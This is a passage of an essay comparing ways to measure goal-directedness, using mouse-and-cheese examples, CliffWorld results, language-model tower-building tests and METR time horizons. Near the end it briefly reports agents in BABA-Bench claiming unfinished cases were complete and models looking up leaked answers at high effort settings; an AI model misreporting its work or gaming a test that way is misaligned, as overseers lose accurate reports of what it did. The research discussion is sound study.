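Multiplying the rewards by any number except 0, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change MEG. If we double the rewards, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same. We would lose this advantage if we fixed β at 1. Doubling the rewards from +1 and −1 to +2 and −2 would then make a mouse that always went to the cheese seem more predictable, raising the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the same change would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss.

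MEG is never negative. A random policy scores 0, and the highest possible score is the sum of log n over all decisions. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. The maximum for the mouse is 0.69 in one trial and 6.93 in ten, because a longer task gives more opportunity to show that behaviour isn't random. Scores from tasks of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

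In ten trials, a mouse that always reached the cheese would have a MEG of 10 bits, the same as its optimisation power on Yudkowsky's measure. A mouse with no better than average luck has an optimisation power of 0.7 bits, whereas a random policy has a MEG of zero. Reaching the cheese eight times gives 4.2 bits of optimisation power, but a policy that averages eight successes has a MEG of only 2.8 bits.

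### Reliable failure

The mouse at 0.2 has the same MEG as the mouse at 0.8. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that "pessimises" a reward function, by doing as badly as possible, can be as goal-directed as one that optimises it. They think this fits the idea that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They also offer a signed version, which is negative if a policy does worse than chance, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

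The unsigned version seems to be a better measure of how organised the behaviour is. The mouse at 0.2 is just as predictable as the mouse at 0.8, and the householder's standard no longer changes anyone's score. The unsigned version also gives the same score to an agent and its dual, which seeks punishments and avoids rewards.

But we can't use either version to determine whether the mouse at 0.2 is avoiding the cheese or trying to reach it with a reversed sense of direction. The unsigned score is 0.19 for both goals. The signed score is 0.19 for avoiding the cheese and −0.19 for seeking it, so anyone who used the signed score to choose between the goals would always conclude that a reliable failure was deliberate.

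### What the mouse can smell

MEG also depends on what the observer counts as the mouse's input. So far, the mouse has observed where the cheese is and sometimes moved the other way. Suppose instead that it can only smell the cheese, that the smell indicates the correct side 80% of the time, and that the mouse always goes to the side the smell indicates. It still reaches the cheese in 80% of trials.

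If we treat the cheese's location as the input, this mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and its MEG is 0.19. If we treat the smell as the input, following it has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and going the other way has −0.6. The mouse always takes the better action, so its MEG is 0.69, the highest possible. MacDermott and colleagues treat smell as an input in a longer version of their example. That seems right here, since the mouse fails one time in five because of its sense of smell and couldn't have done better by choosing differently.

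This doesn't work for every kind of bad nose. If the nose is right only half the time, both moves have the same expected reward whatever the mouse smells, so a mouse that always follows its nose scores 0, the same as one that moves at random. If the nose is wrong 80% of the time, following it is the worst possible policy, and the mouse scores 0.69 on the unsigned version and −0.69 on the signed one. It therefore looks like a perfect avoider of cheese. MEG takes account of what the mouse perceives, but its calculation uses the true relationship between the smell and the cheese rather than the mouse's mistaken belief about it.

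One could try to measure beliefs directly. Arghal and colleagues argue that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the lack of a goal, so one should examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, on the language model in their grid. They recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. If a similar probe showed that the misled mouse represented the cheese on the side it was walking towards, that would be good evidence that it was seeking the cheese.

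### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff, so it has to go down and around. A wind sometimes blows it an extra square up towards the cliff. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

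In one experiment, they made an optimal policy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. They calculated MEG for the true reward function and for the best reward function a small neural network could find. The table includes the score of an optimal policy from their other experiment.

| Share of random actions | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
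| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to 0 as the actions become more random, as one would hope. But the score for the true goal drops from 37.8 to 2.4 when only one action in ten is random, which is a severe penalty for a policy that still does the right thing the rest of the time.

The likely reason is that MEG models an agent as soft-optimal, and a soft-optimal agent makes harmful mistakes less often than harmless ones. If it were trying to avoid the cliff, it would rarely step off, whereas a policy with random slips steps off as readily as it makes a harmless detour. The only soft-optimal policies with a return as poor as the system's are much more random overall, so they predict its many good moves badly. Orseau and colleagues' method would probably still detect the goal, because its model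 of an agent includes exactly this kind of random slip.

The best goal that the neural network found keeps a much higher score, 26.1. The policy is therefore still highly predictable from some goal, though not from the goal its makers gave it. (If the network could represent the true reward function, its score should never be lower than the score for the true goal. It is lower in the top row, 34.3 against 37.8, because the search for a reward function can stop short of the best one.)

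The other experiment kept the policy optimal and made the goal easier by adding more goal squares.

| Number of goal squares | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal falls by about half, but rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the more policies do well at a goal, the less evidence success gives that a system is pursuing it. If every square were a goal square, every policy would have the same return and the score would be 0. MEG accounts for trivial goals automatically, whereas Shimi had to correct for them by counting states.

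The score for the best goal found stays high because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares. A narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better than the actual goal. MEG can therefore be higher for a narrower goal than for the one a system was trained on.

### Equal returns and equal scores

MacDermott and colleagues find the best β by comparing the system's return with that of the soft-optimal policy. They raise β if the system's return is higher, lower β if it is lower, and stop when the two returns are equal. The rate at which the prediction's accuracy changes with β equals the difference between the two returns. Since every system starts with the same accuracy at β = 0, two policies with the same expected return have the same MEG for a given goal in a given environment.

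The mouse that paces in the corridor therefore gets a low score. Suppose it has ten steps, just enough to reach the cheese. A mouse that steps forwards every time has a MEG of 6.93 for reaching the cheese. The pacing mouse never gets there, and neither does a mouse that tries to step backwards every time, so both have the same score. That score is about 0.001, because 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves fail.

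If we don't specify the goal, the pacing mouse has a high MEG. A reward for every step that ends in the fifth or sixth square predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly, and the mouse's MEG for that goal is 6.93. MEG depends only on situations that the mouse gets into, so it isn't affected by how the mouse would behave beyond the sixth square, which was the main evidence that it was after the cheese.

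The same problem arises with AlphaGo. It lost all its games against AlphaGo Zero, as a program that played random legal moves surely would. AlphaGo's MEG for beating this opponent is therefore about 0, like the random program's, even though its moves were very strong. Its MEG for beating Lee Sedol would be very high. Allowing for every level of competence doesn't help here, because the most random strategy that loses nearly every game of Go is close to choosing moves at random. Results like this support the objection in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) that measures such as MEG tend to equate goal-directedness with performance.

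### Cheese in a locked box

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has a MEG of 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected return, so the most random policy with that return is the completely random one, and the goal predicts behaviour no better than chance.

Suppose the cheese is in a locked glass box and the mouse always goes to the side where the box is. No policy can get the cheese, so the mouse's MEG for obtaining it is 0. If someone unlocked the box and the mouse behaved exactly the same way, its MEG would be 0.69.

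The mouse still has a MEG of 0.69 for reaching the cheese's location. The observer has to describe the goal as "the side where the cheese is", even though the mouse can't get the cheese. A fixed preference for the left or the right would score 0, since the mouse goes to each side half the time. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that an observer can fully recognise the goals of a system that follows instructions only by taking the instructions into account.

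They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a goal only through some intermediate state, its MEG for that state is at least as high as its MEG for the goal. The mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only through where it ends up, so it must be at least as directed towards the right location as towards the cheese. When the box is open, both scores are 0.69. Locking the box lowers only the score for the cheese. The scores then fit a mouse that likes to be near cheese. That could be right if the mouse enjoys the smell, but it seems wrong if the mouse is hungry.

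A very small chance of success can greatly change a MEG score. Suppose the lock fails once in a thousand trials, and the mouse can't tell when. Going to the box now has an expected reward of −0.998, and going the other way has −1, so going to the box is the only optimal policy. Since MEG doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, the mouse's score for obtaining the cheese is the full 0.69, even though it fails 999 times in a thousand. If the lock never fails, success is impossible and the score is 0. It is hard to believe that mending the lock could have such a large effect on what the mouse is trying to do.

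MacDermott and colleagues recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about whether a system has a goal. A low score then doesn't show that the system lacks a goal, because the observer may have chosen the wrong variables. A bad choice can also make the score too high. If the chosen variables are the system's own actions, every policy that always takes the same action in a given situation gets the maximum score, because some reward function rewards exactly those actions. They therefore say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces.

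On this reading, a score of 0 is easier to defend when the cheese is locked in the box, because the mouse's single move doesn't show whether it wants to eat the cheese or only to be near it. But the same move doesn't show this when the box is open either, and the score is then 0.69.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they use three variations on the mouse example to criticize behavioural definitions like this one. In one, the mouse may be looking for cheese, but the grid doesn't contain any. Every policy is then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive and that, without some qualification, it implies that any agent is directed towards anything it can't influence.

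This conclusion doesn't hold for MEG, which gives every policy in the empty grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal only in that none has any measured goal-directedness, and MEG doesn't imply that a policy with the highest available score must have the goal.

The example instead shows that MEG is too strict if we want to recognise goals that a system cannot reach, such as catching a mouse in an empty mousehole. A mouse that searches every corner for missing cheese gets the same score as a mouse that wanders at random. The method of Orseau and colleagues has the same problem, because their agent explanation also predicts random behaviour when every action is equally good.

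Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so random behaviour is again indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this isn't a challenge to MEG and present it as a step towards their next example. If staying still is the stone's only action, its highest possible score is log 1, which is 0. If we pretend it can choose left or right but never moves, its choices don't affect the outcome, so the score is still 0. That score is right for a stone, but a hungry mouse in a trap would also get 0, so the score can't distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that is unable to act on it.

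In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof about goals a system cannot affect may or may not cover this case, depending on how we formalise it and what "affecting" a goal means. Their doubt has some basis, because MacDermott and colleagues state the result for cases where no causal path leads from the system's decisions to the goal, and one could draw a path from the mouse's move to its fall into the hole. But the proof relies only on every policy having the same expected return. If the goal is simply to end up in the black hole, that condition holds and the score is 0, however we draw the diagram.

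If the goal is to reach the black hole as soon as possible, and one way is shorter, the mouse's choice matters, and a mouse that always takes the shorter way scores 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the verdict depends on the formalisation, but this is because the two versions describe different goals. A mouse that can't avoid reaching the black hole may still have the goal of reaching it quickly.

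## Measuring performance against what the agent is able to do

MEG gives the mouse with an unreliable nose full marks, but only if the observer treats the smell, and not the cheese's position, as the mouse's input. Everitt and colleagues instead put the agent's abilities into the score. They define goal-directedness as a "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". On this definition, an agent that does its best and still does badly is fully goal-directed. The formula is

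GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return at that capability − random return).

All three are expected returns. The random return is what a policy would get by choosing every action with equal probability. The best return is the highest return any policy could achieve with the agent's relevant abilities.

A score of 1 means that the agent makes full use of what it can do, 0 means that it performs at chance, and a negative score means that it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means that the estimate of the agent's ability was too low, since an agent can't perform better than it is able to.

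Russell and Subramanian had proposed a similar ceiling thirty years earlier. They call a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same task environment. In one of their examples, a machine can reach a decision in three ways, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a six-second deadline, the best it can do is 0.5, so it would be unfair to fault it for not reaching 0.7. But their ceiling depends on the hardware. A good computer running a bad chess program falls far short of it, even if the program uses every ability it has. Everitt and colleagues would instead compare the program with its own best play.

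### The mouse and its nose

In the one-move grid, the random return is 0. A mouse with a perfect sense of smell could earn 1, and one whose nose is right 80% of the time could earn 0.6 by always following it.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Return | Score if the nose is perfect | Score if the nose is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
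| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1 |

The mouse at 0.8 either has a good sense of smell that it doesn't fully use or a poor one that it uses as well as it can. The score distinguishes these cases. If we wrongly thought that its nose was right only 70% of the time, we would calculate a best return of 0.4 and a score of 1.5, which would alert us to the mistake.

Unlike the return, the score stays the same if we assign a reward of 1 to the cheese and 0 to its absence, because (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) is also 0.6. Using the householder's standard still reverses the sign of every score.

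The score is undefined if the mouse's nose is right only half the time, because the best return is then 0, the same as the random return, and the formula divides 0 by 0. The score is also undefined when the cheese is in a locked box. This is arguably better than MEG's score of 0, since an undefined score can't be mistaken for evidence that the mouse doesn't care about the cheese. But if the lock fails once in a thousand trials, a mouse that always goes to the box scores 1, so mending the lock still makes an implausibly large difference to the score.

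It is harder to decide what counts as an ability when the mouse's nose is wrong 80% of the time. If the mouse always follows its nose, its return is −0.6. It could get a return of 0.6 by doing the opposite, and if we count that as something it can do, its score is −1. If it has no way of knowing that its nose is wrong, the best it can do is trust it, so the best return is also −0.6 and its score is 1. To find out whether the nose is at fault, we could put the mouse in the same grid with nuts or seeds. If it goes the wrong way for everything it eats, it probably has a bad nose, but if it does so only for cheese, it is probably avoiding cheese.

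### Do earlier measures only score performance?

Everitt and colleagues object that measures such as MEG ignore differences in capability and therefore measure performance. This is partly self-criticism, because Tom Everitt is also an author of the MEG paper.

The objection seems unfair at first, because MacDermott and colleagues compare a system with models at every level of competence "to avoid assuming that only optimal agents are goal-directed". The unsigned version of MEG can even give its highest score to a policy that always fails, which no measure of performance would do.

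However, MEG allows for incompetence without correcting for it. As a system's return falls towards the random return, its MEG for that goal falls towards 0, whatever the reason. Choosing a different input can correct for a poor sense of smell, but a chess player who sees the whole board and can think only two moves ahead isn't missing any input. This player could get a 1 on the new score, while under MEG the weak moves would count as evidence against the goal of winning.

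MEG has an advantage with easy goals, because it generally falls when a goal gets easier to reach, as it did when CliffWorld had extra goal squares. Under the new formula, an optimal policy would score 1 however many goal squares there were, as long as it did better than chance. MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides of a goal, whereas the new score measures how fully an agent uses its abilities for a goal that somebody has given it.

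### Building towers

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the results are now more useful for evaluating the measure than for describing current AI systems.

Each model worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. It could measure a block any number of times, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the models that readings were noisy and that repeating them would help. They tested the models on four main tasks and on the abilities that each task required.

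| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distracting text and a 20% chance that an action would be replaced by a random one | The same, and building a specified arrangement |
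| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

To find the best return for information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then took the true heights from a run of the main task, added one of these errors to each, and picked the two blocks that now looked tallest. The average true height of these two-block towers over 10,000 simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the main task as in the separate test.

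With three blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two make one of 16.25 cm. Suppose that, given its errors in the separate test, a model should build towers averaging 16.1 cm, but its towers average 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15) / (16.1 − 15), or about 0.82. A model with larger errors might build lower towers and still score 1, if they were as tall as its errors predict.

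They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. They left out runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened mainly with the smaller models. Leaving out these runs could have inflated their scores, since a model that strays from the task without finishing may lack the goal-directedness that the test is meant to measure.

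### What the models did

Most of the models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on information gathering and the combined task were small enough to be due to chance.

The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings of each block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. This matters a good deal because the readings are so noisy. If one block is 9 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm, the shorter one will look taller about 34% of the time after one reading of each, but only about 11% of the time after nine readings of each.

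In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. One reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it did not, and it built a poor pair of towers. In a run of the information-gathering task, however, it had measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the tallest possible tower.

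Long conversations can also make language models perform worse, which might have explained the difference. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length wasn't the main problem, though it did affect Gemini 1.5 Flash in some cases.

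The scores also differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they built towers about as well within the full task as they did separately. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement separately but did no better than the other models on the full task.

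The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Two other tests gave partial support. In one, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed on reaching a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. The models' persistence matched their goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight. The other test counted how many readings a model took when estimating a single height. The median number matched the scores for every model but Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean did not, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept measuring, which inflated their averages.

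In some runs of the information-gathering task, Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", and in others they told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level predicted from its separate tests.

### Unable or unwilling

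The method works only if the separate tests show what a model can do. If a model underperforms equally in the tests and in the main task, its score will be 1. Similarly, a mouse with a perfect sense of smell that uses it properly only some of the time, and chooses the correct side in 80% of trials in every test, would look like a mouse doing its best with a poor sense of smell.

Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than long tasks. They argue that their results support this assumption, since otherwise the scores would all have been 1 or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall. The results are good evidence that most of the models tried harder in the subtasks, but not that they tried as hard as they could. A model could therefore score 1 without trying its hardest. Several models scored 1 on the cognitive-effort task and lower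 on other tasks.

A model must also understand how the subtasks fit together. If it can measure blocks and build towers but doesn't realise that it should measure first, its low score reflects poor planning. The logs showed that the models nearly always understood what to do, though in the three tasks with two towers, some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

This assumption is much less safe for longer tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests newer models as agents that act on behalf of patients. Most unfinished runs ended because the agent stopped, not because it ran out of actions, and agents often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. Two of the models nearly always succeeded when given a verified route through each case, so these failures may not reflect a lack of effort, even though they look like it.

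| Condition | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full test | 29.8% | 44.0% |
| Full test, with a verified route | 91.5% | 97.2% |
| Full test, with reasoning turned down | 10.6% | 17.0% |

If we measured capability by success when given a route, and assumed that random actions would never succeed, the two models would score about 0.33 and 0.45 for goal-directedness. Those scores would be misleading because the models' main problem was finding the route, which is also an ability.

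The bottom row raises another difficulty, since users can now choose how much reasoning many models do. Gemini 3.7 Flash with its reasoning turned down scores about 0.36 if we compare it with the same model at full strength, but 1 if we treat the restricted version as a separate system with its own ceiling. Taking the highest setting as the ceiling doesn't work either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) examines eight models and finds that higher settings lead them to look up existing answers and check their own work more, neither of which reliably improves results. Once the researchers fixed the test environment to stop answers from leaking, all eight solved fewer problems at their highest setting, which shows that part of the apparent ceiling came from access to the answers.

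Even a single decision can be hard to classify. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research, an agent had about 21 hours left and a training run that needed about 10. It stopped the run to look for a more efficient method and got a worse result. *InnovatorBench* calls this impatience, but the agent may have been trying hard but judging badly.

We can locate such failures by giving a model the correct answers to the earlier steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's intrinsic capability at a step as its chance of getting that step right when it has the correct answers to the steps before it. In the blocks world, we could tell a model the true heights partway through the combined task. If it then built the best towers, we would conclude that its measuring had been at fault, but we still wouldn't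 know whether it couldn't measure well or didn't try.

To look for the model's limitations, Arghal and colleagues checked its wrong moves against the map of the grid that they had decoded from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were among the best moves on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 88% on grids with few walls to 37% in mazes. Some of these matches are probably luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. But many of the mistakes do seem to come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

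A model may also have competing goals, because developers often train models to be helpful, to keep their answers short and to finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be balancing precision against brevity. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model could therefore score low while working very effectively towards another goal.

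### Time horizons

Most evaluations of AI agents don't try to separate effort from ability. A prominent example is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to task length and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

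*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper on time horizons, put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30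 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A time horizon doesn't distinguish between reasons for failure. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It might have been unable to do the tasks it always failed, or it might have given up on them too soon, but its time horizon would be the same either way.

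METR tries to get the best out of each model. Before the main test, it chooses suitable software for running the model and fixes spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. Afterwards, it checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. These steps make a time horizon more like an estimate of capability, the ceiling in Everitt and colleagues' formula, than a measure of how fully a model uses its capability.

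Effort still affects the result. The original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Recovering from a mistake takes persistence as well as skill, as in the example of the falling tower. Time horizons could therefore grow partly because models give up less easily, and we couldn't tell from the time horizon alone how much of the growth came from this.

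### A fitness function with a handicap

Everitt and colleagues' score is rather like a golf handicap, which adjusts a player's result for how well that player normally does. A handicap can let a weak golfer beat a champion, but the adjusted score still depends on how many strokes the golfer takes.

The new score always ranks agents of equal ability in the same environment as the return does. In the one-move grid, the score of a mouse with a perfect nose is its return, 2p − 1. In the corridor, the mouse that paces near the cheese forever and the mouse that always steps backwards get the same score if they are equally able to walk, because neither ever gets the cheese.

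A score that compares performance with ability is not strictly a fitness function, because it also depends on what else the agent could have done. But it measures that ability by success too, in easier subtasks. If an agent failed at every subtask, it would have no measurable ability to compare its performance with.

The adjustment works for an agent that sometimes succeeds, but not for one whose best play is no more successful than random play. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's return was 0.6, and a random player's would be about −1. If AlphaGo was playing as well as it could, its best return was also 0.6, so its score is 1. Against AlphaGo Zero, its actual return, its best return and the random return are all about −1, so its score is undefined or depends on differences too small to measure in a hundred games.

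Tests of persistence don't have this limitation. Psychologists sometimes give people scrambled words to solve, including some with no solution, and record how long they keep trying. *Just Do It!?* (2025) also separates effort from success, in a study of whether agents that operate computers press on with tasks when they shouldn't. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions, and judges separately whether the agent intended to do something undesirable and whether it fully carried this out. An agent can therefore be judged to have had the intention even if it failed. However, the language model may judge wrongly, and an agent's stated reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour.

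Everitt and colleagues' score also can't show that a system has a goal. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold makes full use of its one ability, so it scores 1 for keeping the room warm. A mouse that walks towards strong smells purely out of habit could score 1 for seeking cheese.

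## Testing for a goal by changing the situation

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that follows strong smells out of habit can behave identically in the grid. We can tell them apart by changing something that matters only to a mouse with the goal, such as how much it likes cheese or which move leads to the cheese, and seeing whether the mouse's behaviour changes. This test works even if the mouse never gets any cheese.

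### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists use a test like this to separate goal-directed action from habit. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then paired one food with illness so that the rats came to dislike it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

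Withholding the food is essential because, if the lever had still delivered it, the rats could have learnt from each press that the result was now unpleasant, and even a habit would have weakened. Without it, they had to combine two things they had learnt separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was now bad. A habit is a direct link from a situation to a response, built up by past rewards. Learning to dislike a food doesn't affect that link, so a rat pressing out of habit should press as much as before. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

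No rat earned any food in the final test, so all the rats had the same return and differed only in how much they pressed. Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this ability to combine a goal with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

A practised rat may be better at getting food than a novice but more likely to fail the test. Adams found in 1982 that devaluation affects rats less after long training, which suggests that practice turns an action into a habit. However, Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Devaluation also tends to have a larger effect under reward schedules where faster pressing earns more food than under those where extra presses earn little.

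The test can miss a goal if the animal doesn't know that the outcome has changed. Later work by Dickinson and Balleine suggests that rats learn a food's new value largely by eating it again. A rat that hasn't yet eaten it again might keep pressing for food that it would now dislike.

Suppose we pair cheese with illness and then return the mice to the grid, with the cheese sealed in a box. The table shows what we would expect if the illness made them indifferent to cheese or made them want to avoid it.

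| Explanation of the mouse's behaviour | Probability of moving towards the cheese before | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese but makes mistakes | 0.8 | Falls to 0.5, or to 0.2 if it now avoids cheese |
| Walks towards strong smells out of habit | 0.8 | Stays at 0.8 |
| Avoids cheese | 0.2 | Stays at 0.2 or falls |
| Wants cheese but has a reversed sense of direction | 0.2 | Rises to 0.5, or to 0.8 if it now avoids cheese |

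No score based on their original behaviour could distinguish the mice in the last two rows. Locking the box doesn't affect this test, whereas it reduced a mouse's MEG for obtaining cheese to 0. But the test assumes that illness makes cheese less attractive, which we would need to check by offering the mouse some. Results from the grid are also harder to interpret than results from the lever, because illness could put a mouse off the smell of cheese and so weaken a habit of following it.

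### Would the system adapt?

Another approach is to change what an action does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse can't see it before choosing. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

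0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

because it can also slip to the left when the cheese happens to be there. The table shows how its chances change with the ice and the cheese.

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
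| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants the cheese and knows the odds will choose right, left, left and right in the four rows. A mouse that always goes right does just as well in the top row, but does not adapt in the next two.

Kenton and colleagues represent such experiments as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. It also contains the rule that determines each of these, called its mechanism. The mechanisms are, in the same order, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds of the cheese being in each place. The method has four steps.

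1. Change one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and draw an arrow from it to the policy if the policy changes. The mouse that wants cheese gets an arrow from the ice and another from the cheese odds.
2. Make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random, and change the ice again. The mouse now has no reason to adapt, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
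3. Make the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position, for instance by carrying it to a random square, and change the cheese odds again. If the policy no longer responds, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice would do.
4. If the arrow from the cheese odds passes these checks, label the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the mouse values.

Kenton and colleagues ask what the mouse would do if the world were different. If it would always go right, the causal graph has no arrows leading to its policy, so their method finds no agent. This avoids a problem with Orseau and colleagues' method, which could not reliably distinguish a goal from a simple rule in such a small world.

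The mouse must be able to learn about each change, so the experimenter has to return it to the grid many times and measure its policy once it has stopped learning. A precise measurement would take infinitely many trials. The graph is guaranteed to be correct only if the experimenter can also make each variable depend on its causes in any way. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to label the mechanisms by hand, and that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer. The choice of variables can also change the answer. For example, if the graph left out the cheese, the mouse would appear to value its position for its own sake. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, commented on a forum post by zac_kenton that the work's main value is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant".

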